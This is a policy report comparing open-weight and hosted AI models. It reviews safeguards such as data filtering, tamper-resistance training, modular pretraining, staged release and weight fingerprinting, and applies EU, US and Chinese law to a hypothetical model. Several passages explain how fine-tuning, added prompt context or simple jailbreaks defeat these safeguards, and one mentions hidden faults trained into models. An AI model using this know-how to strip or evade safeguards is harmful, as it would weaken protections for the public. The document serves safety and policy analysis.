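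|---|---|---|
| Further training on the dangerous subject | Resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way much sooner |
| Further training on ordinary text | Stayed ignorant | Soon lost its protection |
| A passage containing the answer, placed in the prompt | Answered well | Still answered badly |
| Further training and the passage together | Answered well | Answered well |

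The result for ordinary text means that honest users, such as a hospital fine-tuning a filtered model on its clinical notes, will not restore the missing knowledge by accident.

Filtering fails when someone supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well whenever the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could presumably find such papers itself. They reply that a person with the same tool could read the papers without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because a beginner may need the model to explain them. However, Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own fields better than beginners do, so a model that knows no virology may likewise be bad at finding the right paper. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

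Ten thousand steps is also a modest amount of training. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and anyone able to run it could run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training text would be harder to get than computing time. The biology documents they used were fairly harmless, yet they came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. Assembling dangerous material would take expertise. If they are right, filtering is most effective against people who lack that expertise and least effective against a government laboratory.

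It is unclear how well the method works on larger models. The test models were small, weaker than others of their size and not trained to hold conversations. According to Casper and colleagues, a form of filtering proved ineffective when OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. Developers rarely say how much they removed or how, which makes it hard to explain why one attempt worked and another did not. Mistakes are also expensive, since a developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its filter missed something. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a July 2026 post by Thinking Machines, the company that studied LoRA adapters, also raises the possibility that a model that reasons well might work out some of what the filter removed.

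How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Earlier research by other teams found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer, and sometimes made them easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better for facts than for behaviour. Precise facts about a virus appear in a small number of documents, but a model can learn to be rude, or to go along with a harmful request, from almost any text. A filter is therefore unlikely to stop a model from writing a fraudulent email.

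The team also trained models on false biology documents, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. It found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps by making the models better at guessing.

Filtering training data affects legitimate users only if they work near the forbidden subject. A virologist loses more from filtering than from refusals, because a vetting programme can exempt users from refusals but cannot restore knowledge the model never had. The virologist can still put the relevant papers in the prompt, and a hospital could add treatment guidelines to its retrieval index for its infectious disease ward. This workaround makes filtering tolerable for doctors, but attackers can use it too, so the filter is imperfect against them.

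### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the trouble with hacking

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot AI tried a related measure against hacking, removing cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so K3.1 Pro kept about five-sixths of its improvement. It still matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so the removal would hinder few attackers.

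Moonshot's removal of material did not test the method in *Deep Ignorance*. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model shares its base with Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, when developers have a model practise tasks and reward success. The removed material therefore probably came from that later stage, and the base model had already learned from the original documents.

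Later training strongly affects how well a model can hack. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, that model uses the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its improvements come from later training. With two hours per task, GLM-5.2 solved 29 of the 869 tasks in ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software flaws, and GLM-5.3 solved 105. Z.ai wrote that this ability "developed faster than we expected", but it must have expected some improvement, because it had given the model hacking tasks to practise on, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Filtering the documents used to train the base model would not have prevented this gain, because it came from practice.

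Hacking is also harder to separate from useful work than virology is. A model that can trace a fault through a large program can help repair the fault or exploit it, and customers pay for that skill. Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an open problem. A developer could withhold practice at writing exploits and still teach general programming. Moonshot may have done roughly this, but the result suggests that most of the hacking ability survives. An attacker could probably restore some of what is lost, since practice problems from hacking competitions are easy to find.

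The reduction also hinders security teams, because a bank that downloads K3.1 Pro to test its own systems gets the same reduced model as a criminal does. The cut is small, so neither loses much.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Another approach is to make the safeguards hard to remove. The realistic aim is to make removal take more effort, ideally about as much as training a new model.

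The best-known attempt is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024. During training, TAR simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful material, measures how much the copy has learned, and adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this many times while also training the original on ordinary text to keep it useful.

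Confidence in TAR fell after other researchers tested it. O'Brien and colleagues cite tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025, both of which found that models protected by TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. The models also produced less fluent text and did worse on subjects unrelated to the safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their own comparison because it was expensive to run and delicate.

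TAR's problems are typical of such defences. Their developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but Casper and colleagues write that the best methods last for several hundred training steps when independent teams attack them. One step can use many examples, so the two figures are closer than they look, but the independent results are still much worse than the 10,000 steps that filtered models withstood. A likely reason is that each method trains the model against only a few kinds of attack, and a real attacker may use another kind or different settings. A developer's own tests can therefore overstate a safeguard's durability, because they cover only the attacks the developer thought of.

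"Unlearning" methods, which try to erase a subject from a finished model, have a similar record. Tse and colleagues conclude that they hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it. In one study, fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples brought the knowledge back, so a law firm could restore it by accident while adapting the model to its own work.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel are more hopeful in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They accept that critics have found these methods either harmful to useful abilities or easy to get around, but they think it is far too early to dismiss them and want developers to invest more. Some evidence supports using them as an extra layer. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking to filtered models, the combination resisted more kinds of attack than either measure alone, including attacks that placed a passage in the prompt. It still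 failed when the attacker also trained the model further.

Many organisations download a model for the legitimate purpose of fine-tuning it. A safeguard that makes the weights hard to change in one way may make other changes harder too, and any loss of fluency affects legitimate users as well. Filtering does not make fine-tuning harder or reduce fluency.

### Knowledge in removable modules

Filtering training data forces a developer to decide before training whether users may have the knowledge in question, and the decision must be the same for all of them. The developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but few companies could afford to train a leading model five times.

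*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a cheaper method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. Each layer of the model gets a small extra group of weights, called a module, for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a virology paper, it predicts the text using both its general weights and its virology module. The training software then adjusts mainly the virology module, sometimes leaving the general weights untouched. Knowledge of virology collects in that module, which the developer can later delete.

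The team began with a very small model trained on two million children's stories, and showed that they could switch off topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million weights on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. Deleting a module removed the model's knowledge of that subject almost as well as never training on it. Performance on general text stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

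The removal also withstood further training on the deleted subject about as well as filtering did, presumably because, as with filtering, the remaining weights had never learned much about the subject. When the team tried an unlearning method on a finished model, further training restored nearly all of the model's ability in the subject.

With GRAM, one training run replaces several, because a developer can keep or delete each of four modules to get 16 (2⁴) versions of a single model. GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data, as might happen with a huge collection of web pages. Filtering treated the unlabelled virology papers as ordinary text, so the model learned from them. With GRAM, much of what the model learned from those papers still ended up in the virology module.

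A developer of open-weight models could publish the version without the virology module and offer the complete one to vetted laboratories through an API. A press release from AE Studio quotes Dario Amodei naming modular training among promising ways to make open-weight models safer. Legitimate virologists would be better served by this arrangement than by filtering, because the complete model would retain the knowledge and they could apply for access. The developer would have to host the complete version itself, because a module sent to approved laboratories as a file could leak, as Meta's first LLaMA did.

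The evidence so far comes from small models, the largest of which had 5 billion weights. Kimi K3 has 560 times as many. Across the sizes tested, removal seemed to work better as the models grew, but this depends on the measure used. The team scored each model by how much of its training an ordinary model of the same size would need to do equally well. By that measure, larger models fell further behind after losing a module. But a large model without its virology module still did better on virology than a small model without one, so a larger relative loss does not show that a model is safe.

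Roland and colleagues also leave open how to turn such a model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic has not used the method in its products. A model without the module could presumably still use a virology paper in its prompt, as filtered models can.

### Releasing in stages

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners tested it first, in controlled settings. Z.ai then offered access through an API, and later published the weights under a permissive licence. According to Axios, the company acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

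*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, contrasts these temporary limits with OpenAI and Anthropic's continuing requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models. Tse and colleagues present the GLM-5.3 release as an example of good practice, but several of them work for Z.ai, so this is partly the company's assessment of itself.

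Outsiders cannot tell whether the partners found anything in the two weeks or what Z.ai changed, because the model card gives GLM-5.3's hacking scores in detail but no findings from the safety review. In Anthropic's later tests, simple techniques usually got past the model's safeguards, which suggests that any strengthening did not go far. The time may have been more useful to defenders. Mozilla can send out two Firefox updates in two weeks, but a hospital that needs nine months to replace a database would gain little.

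Moonshot followed a similar order with K3.1 Pro, offering the model through its own apps and API in October and promising the weights by 4 November. The delay may have had more to do with business than with safety. Maier pointed out at the time that nobody outside the company could check its published scores until the weights were released.

Thinking Machines gives the fullest account of what each stage is for:

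| Who gets access | Kind of access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders | Questions and answers through an API | Find and repair weaknesses before attackers have the model |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | The model's internal workings | Learn how its safeguards fail and how dangerous it could become |
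| The public | A monitored, hosted service | See how people misuse the model while the provider can still respond |
| Anyone | The weights | Let people run, study and change the model without permission |

The company does not treat this as a timetable. At each point the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports, which may mean stopping before the last row. Hosted fine-tuning is a middle stage that gives customers much of the benefit of open weights while letting the provider watch for abuse and withdraw access. It carries more risk than simple API access because customers can train a model towards harmful uses. Thinking Machines sells such a service, called Tinker, and so has a commercial reason to recommend it.

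The company applied its approach to Inkling and Inkling-Small, two open-weight models it released in 2026. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. Those versions gave no help with weapons or hacking beyond what existing open-weight models already gave, and the company published the weights. This was more testing than most developers report, but it compared the models with what was already public, a baseline that rises with every release.

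The post also leaves the hardest questions open: what evidence should justify moving to the next stage, what should halt the process, and how to tell whether society is ready. Thinking Machines promises a more detailed framework. Until it or somebody else provides one, developers must judge for themselves when to continue a staged release. Özcan and colleagues object to this reliance on developers' judgement and suggest that the weights of some advanced models should go only to verified users for approved purposes.

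Engineers have also proposed ways to hand over a model without handing over all of it. Casper and colleagues describe three:

- In split deployment, the user's machine runs some layers of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. The two have to exchange data for every piece of text, which makes the model slow, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.
- Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips. Smaller organisations may be unable to afford them.
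- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer run an encrypted model without decrypting it. Current methods can only handle models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b.

None of these is an open release in the usual sense, because the user cannot run the whole model independently. They could be a step toward one.

Staged release delays legitimate users as well as attackers, which can matter in an emergency. Hugging Face told reporters that it had used GLM-5.2 to investigate a recent security breach after the safeguards on leading American models hindered the investigation. If Z.ai had still been restricting GLM-5.2 to selected partners, the investigators might not have been able to use it.

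### Marking and tracing models

Once copies of a model are circulating, the remaining technical measures help people find out where the model or its output came from, but they do not stop anyone from using the model.

Software can watermark generated text by slightly favouring certain words according to a secret pattern, which readers don't notice but a detector can find in a long enough passage. The program that runs the model usually adds this watermark, so it is most useful when the operator wants to cooperate, as when a school needs to recognise essays from its own system.

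Developers can also mark the weights so that they can recognise copies. One method trains the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. Another adds a faint pattern to the weights, which the developer can look for if it obtains the file. A stronger mark is harder to remove but easier to notice, and more likely to affect the model's answers. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such marks with some effort, but that the marks still make anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

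A third technique compares the weights themselves and needs no mark. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only a little, so a fine-tuned model still resembles its parent. Researchers can test whether two models have a common origin, and have reconstructed family trees from the weights alone. The comparison requires access to both models' files. Moonshot could use it to check whether a company selling a supposedly original model had adapted Kimi K3, whose licence covers fine-tuned versions. The police could use it to connect an altered model on a suspect's computer with one published online.

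Proof of training is a cryptographic record that an honest developer can use to show that a model went through a particular training process, ideally without revealing the training data. Such a record would help a hospital choosing between adapted versions of gpt-oss from unfamiliar publishers, because a malicious publisher could have trained a hidden fault into its version.

These techniques place little burden on ordinary users. The main risk to users is a false match, especially if a teacher or a court treats a detector's result as certain.

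### What hosting platforms can check

Most people get open-weight models from a few sites, mainly Hugging Face and, in China, ModelScope. These platforms decide which models to host and who may download them. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms, along with companies that run models for others, as the main places left to check users' identities and watch for misuse.

So far the checks are loose. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards have appeared since its release. Casper and colleagues say that platforms struggle to find and remove models that break their rules. There are many models, new ones arrive constantly, and testing each one takes computing power. Licence conditions also tend to disappear when people upload adapted models. The new model's page may not repeat the original's restrictions on use, so the next person to download it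 may never learn of them.

Platforms have some data on how a model spreads. Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3 shows about 410,000 downloads in a month, three fine-tuned versions and 37 compressed ones. Comparing weights could reveal further copies that their uploaders had not linked to the original. A platform could compare weights when a file is uploaded and look more closely at descendants of the few models that are dangerous without their refusals, which would take far less work than testing every upload.

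A platform would still have to decide what to remove. Deleting an image generator tailored to make sexual pictures of a particular woman is an easy decision, but a text model without refusals is harder because it also has legitimate users. The platform could ask for identification before such a download, as gated releases already do. That would discourage casual misuse, but everyone else would lose some privacy.

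## How current law treats the two kinds of model

Whether European and American laws on the most capable AI models apply depends mainly on how much computation the developer used in training. It usually depends less on whether the developer publishes the weights, except in export law.

To see where the form of release makes a difference, suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion trains a language model called Heron, using 2 × 10²⁶ operations (additions or multiplications). The company could keep the weights and sell access through an API, or publish them on Hugging Face under Apache 2.0, the licence OpenAI chose for gpt-oss. It also trains a smaller model, Heron Mini, with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and releases it the same way as Heron.

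### What the European Union asks of every provider

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, and one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Both Herons qualify. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

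The duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under its own name. They apply wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges for the model. The guidelines list an API, a public download and a cloud service among the ways of placing a model on the market, so the Act applies to Heron in either form. If the company uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the provider is still the company, not Hugging Face.

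The Act's *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, and Article 54 give the company five main duties:

- to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- to tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do;
- to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for publishers who have reserved their rights;
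- to publish a summary of the training content;
- to appoint a representative in the EU, because the company is based outside it.

The company can avoid these duties by clearly excluding the European market. If it offered the model through an API, it would turn away European customers. If it released the weights, it could only forbid European use in the licence, and anyone in Europe could still download them. If a small Spanish firm then built Heron into a product and sold it in the EU, the Commission would treat that firm as the model's provider. Anyone choosing an open-weight model therefore has reason to check whether its licence excludes Europe.

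Other rules apply to finished products. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people they are dealing with AI, and generated text, images, audio and video must carry marks that software can detect. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, notes that generators already on sale by that date had until 2 December to add the marks. These duties fall on the company if it runs its own Heron chatbot, and on a Dutch retailer if the retailer builds a chatbot on the published weights.

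The regulator changes too. The European Commission's AI Office supervises products whose maker also made the underlying model, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). National authorities supervise most others, so the Dutch retailer would deal with a Dutch regulator.

Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The ban applies equally to hosted and downloaded generators, but is much harder to enforce against someone running one at home.

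### The partial exemption for free and open-source models

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt some open models from three of the five duties: documentation for authorities, information for companies that build on the model, and a European representative. The duties to have a copyright policy and a summary of the training data still apply. The Commission reasons that publishing weights reveals a lot about a model but little about the data used to train it.

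To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence has to let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Act does not ask for the training data or code, so it is easier to satisfy than the Open Source Initiative's definition. But many open-weight models would still fail because of their licences. The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a model:

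- limits to research or non-commercial use;
- a ban on redistribution;
- an extra licence for companies above a certain number of users;
- separate commercial licences for particular uses.

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 would very probably fail, because it requires larger companies to sign a separate agreement before selling access to the model. Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which closely matches the third example. Apache 2.0 has no such terms.

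An exempt model's licence may forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the limits are proportionate and do not single out particular groups. The developer may also verify users before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. A developer could therefore gate a release to keep some control over who gets the weights first without losing the exemption.

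The developer also must not make money from access to the model. The Commission counts some indirect methods as charging, such as offering a model only on the developer's own website and showing advertisements there, or requiring users to provide personal data for purposes other than security. Optional paid services are allowed, so the company could publish Heron Mini for free and sell hosted access to customers who don't want to run it themselves.

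The company therefore has all five duties for Heron Mini if it offers the model only through an API, and two if it publishes the weights under Apache 2.0. This reduction, mostly in paperwork, is the clearest advantage the Act gives to open release.

### Why Heron loses the exemption

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act defines as large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Training Heron took 20 times that amount, so publishing its weights does not exempt it from any of the five duties. Training Heron Mini took half the threshold amount, but the Commission can still designate a smaller model as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

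The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, this can mean notifying it before training starts. The company may argue that Heron is exceptional and poses no systemic risk, perhaps because the training went badly and the model is weak, but it cannot rely on its safeguards to show this. The Commission treats safeguards as a way of managing the risk after a model has been classified, so a hosted Heron with excellent filters gets the same classification as a downloadable one with none.

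Providers of models classified as having systemic risk have additional duties under *Article 55*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises these as testing the model (including by attacking it), assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model and its infrastructure against cyberattack.

The wording is the same for both forms of release. The Commission expects a provider to keep assessing and reducing risk for as long as the model is in use. The company can do this throughout if it hosts Heron, but if it publishes the weights, it has to do most of the work before release.

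The duty to protect the model makes least sense for published weights, which no longer need protecting from theft. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models agree to secure a model's weights until they delete them or make them publicly available. The Code also waives the security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

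Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act. It has to show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties, and should expect more requests for information. According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, while Meta has not.

### When someone who changes a model becomes its provider

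Fine-tuning rarely makes an organisation a provider. The Commission considers an organisation that modifies a model to be a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

A hospital would come nowhere near that. Suppose it trains gpt-oss-120b on 10,000 consultations of 6,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 180 million tokens. A common estimate is six operations per token for each weight in use, and gpt-oss-120b uses about 5.1 billion of its weights at a time:

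6 × 5.1 billion × 180 million ≈ 5.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

When a modifier cannot find or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP for ordinary models and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for those with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 6,000 times the compute the hospital used.

For a model as large as Heron, the guide allows very extensive changes. A third of Heron's 2 × 10²⁶ training operations is about 6.7 × 10²⁵. A company could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train Heron to break into computer systems, five times the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk, and stay below that threshold. The guide is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the model's capabilities had changed significantly. But someone who removes Heron's refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning would almost certainly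 not count as a provider.

The original developer remains responsible for its own risk assessment. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. People routinely remove refusals from open-weight models, so the company could hardly leave this out of its assessment of Heron.

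A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modifier also takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

When a customer fine-tunes a model by uploading examples through a company's API, the company rather than the customer might count as having modified the model. The Commission says that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding who made a modification, and the customer never has that control.

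### Inspections, fines and recalls

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to comply or reduce a risk. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

The company could comply fully for the hosted version of Heron, but not for weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission's strongest remedy is therefore much weaker against the open-weight release, which is harder to control.

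Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for a provider that refuses to supply information or give access for testing. With revenue of 2 billion dollars, Heron's developer could be fined up to 60 million dollars. A university spin-off with hardly any revenue would face the 15 million euro limit, though the Act requires fines to be proportionate.

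Models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, gets the extra time, but OpenAI's gpt-oss, released three days after the cut-off, does not.

Early enforcement will probably be mild. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues and turns to formal powers if those fail. Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff, and cites a recommendation that it have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 scientists now advises the office. Companies that build on a model can report its provider to the office through a dedicated channel, which may help it find problems that a small staff would miss.

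### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Most of its duties fall on those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded 500 million dollars in the previous year. Heron's developer meets both conditions. Training Heron Mini alone would not have brought it under the law.

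The company must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage in a single incident. When it deploys Heron, it must publish a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and each violation can bring a penalty of up to a million dollars.

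SB 53 has no open-source exemption. It defines deployment as making a model available to someone else for use, modification or copying, which covers an API and a download alike. A few clauses still affect them differently:

| Part of SB 53 | Heron through an API | Heron as open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | The framework has to cover it for as long as the company keeps them unreleased | The framework has to cover it only until publication |
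| Theft or alteration of weights that leads to injury | A reportable incident | Not reportable on this ground, since anyone may copy or alter them |
| Learning of other incidents | The company has its own logs | The company depends on outside reports |

The law also accounts for marginal risk. It disregards dangerous information that a model gives out if people can find much the same information elsewhere, unless the other source is itself a large AI model. Heron's developer could therefore cite a textbook but not Kimi K3. This stops successive developers from each excusing a release by citing the previous one, but only where the risk comes from information rather than from skills such as hacking.

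Someone who fine-tunes Heron falls under SB 53 only if their own training uses more than 10²⁶ operations. The law places no duties on someone who removes Heron's refusals using less compute than that, even if they are in California.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's first version would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule could have blocked an open release of a dangerous model while allowing a hosted release with good filters, since the safeguards would affect how much risk the deployment created. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature align it closely with SB 53, and the legislature removed the prohibition.

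The amended law uses the same thresholds for computation and revenue. It sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and raises fines to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Like SB 53, it applies the same standard to hosted and open models. Neither state requires permission before release, so the company can publish Heron's weights as long as it also publishes its safety documents and follows its own framework.

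### American export controls

Export law makes the sharpest distinction between the two versions of Heron, and it can be harder on the hosted one.

Under the federal Export Administration Regulations, making software available for download abroad counts as an export. The regulations do not cover software published without restrictions on who may have it or pass it on. They therefore do not apply to Heron's weights if the company posts them on Hugging Face for everyone, but they do apply if it sends the weights privately to a customer in France. Most ordinary software needs no licence to go there, however.

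The export rules for hosted access also used to be simple. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Commerce Department had long held that a foreigner using software on an American server did not receive an export, provided they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. A German using Heron through an API meets those conditions.

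The directive that shut off Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 departed from this view by requiring a licence before any foreign person could use the model. In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Egan (2026), a former legal adviser to the State Department and the National Security Council, called the controls unprecedented. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) describes the order as treating access to a hosted model as an export. The government lifted the directive within weeks, but the company selling Heron through an API still has to allow for a similar directive.

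In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most capable closed models abroad, with an exclusion for published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open development outside the controls. A company could have avoided the licence requirement by publishing its model's weights. The government never enforced the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

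The new rule controls computing power. It requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will supply a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or certain other countries. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3. A Chinese company could therefore probably rent enough computing to run a model of that size and stay below the threshold, but it would have much more trouble renting enough to train one.

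Officials have also discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes suggested export controls and other limits to retaliate against Chinese companies for allegedly using American models' outputs to copy them. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations have warned against broad restrictions. These are proposals, and an American hospital can still legally download Kimi K3.

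A law requiring a licence to publish weights would also have to survive a constitutional challenge, because American courts have treated some computer code as speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights qualify, but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system regardless. A rule about how securely a company runs its API would hardly raise this problem.

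### Federal commitments, testing and bills

In 2024 the federal government considered restricting open weights and decided to wait. President Biden had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, for advice. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions at that time but was not strong enough to rule them out later. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and restrict access if the risks became serious enough. The report was not binding, and it assessed the models of 2024, which were far less capable at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

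The main federal measure now is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for all AI. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

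These commitments concern how a company is run, and several of the six both publish open weights and sell hosted models. An auditor could check whether a company followed its own procedures before either kind of release. But no Chinese developer is on the list, so the Accord does not cover the makers of the strongest open-weight models. Heron's developer would take on the commitments only if it joined.

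Federal testing is easier to arrange for open models. CAISI, the government's testing centre, needs a developer's help to examine a closed model with its safeguards turned off. It can download and test an open model without asking, as it can with Kimi K3 now that Moonshot has published the weights. No federal statute requires Heron's developer to submit the model before release, and a bad result would not by itself make publication illegal.

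Congress has not passed a general law on the most capable models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would bar companies from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). For an open-weight model, the court would have to rule before the weights were published.

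Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws, and the company has promised to rewrite that part. Any bill the present Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

### China

China's binding rules on generative AI apply mainly to services. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, cover anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including through an API. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures do not cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.

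If the company sold Heron to the Chinese public through an API, it would have to meet these requirements. If it published the weights and a company in Shanghai built a public chatbot on them, the Shanghai company would have to meet the requirements. A Chinese engineering firm that used Heron only for its own staff would generally fall outside the measures.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, guides developers and users but carries no penalties of its own. The government has been interested in open models since at least the 2025 version, which warned that flaws in an open model could spread to everything built on it and that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones.

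China's proposed export controls on AI would matter more if Heron's developer were Chinese. The commerce ministry published the draft on 16 October 2026, and it lists 23 technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of one through a website, app or API. The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports.

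Kimi K3's published weights should therefore be exempt, but the exemption may not cover the weights of Moonshot's next model before they are released. If the final list includes that kind of model, Moonshot might need a licence to publish, even if the procedure is simple. The government could then stop an open release before it happened. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

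Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese Heron could serve foreign customers from servers in Hangzhou without an export licence, whereas the American government has already shown with its directive that it may require one for hosted access.

### Heron's duties compared

The table assumes that the developer is the Californian company, except in the row on China's draft controls.

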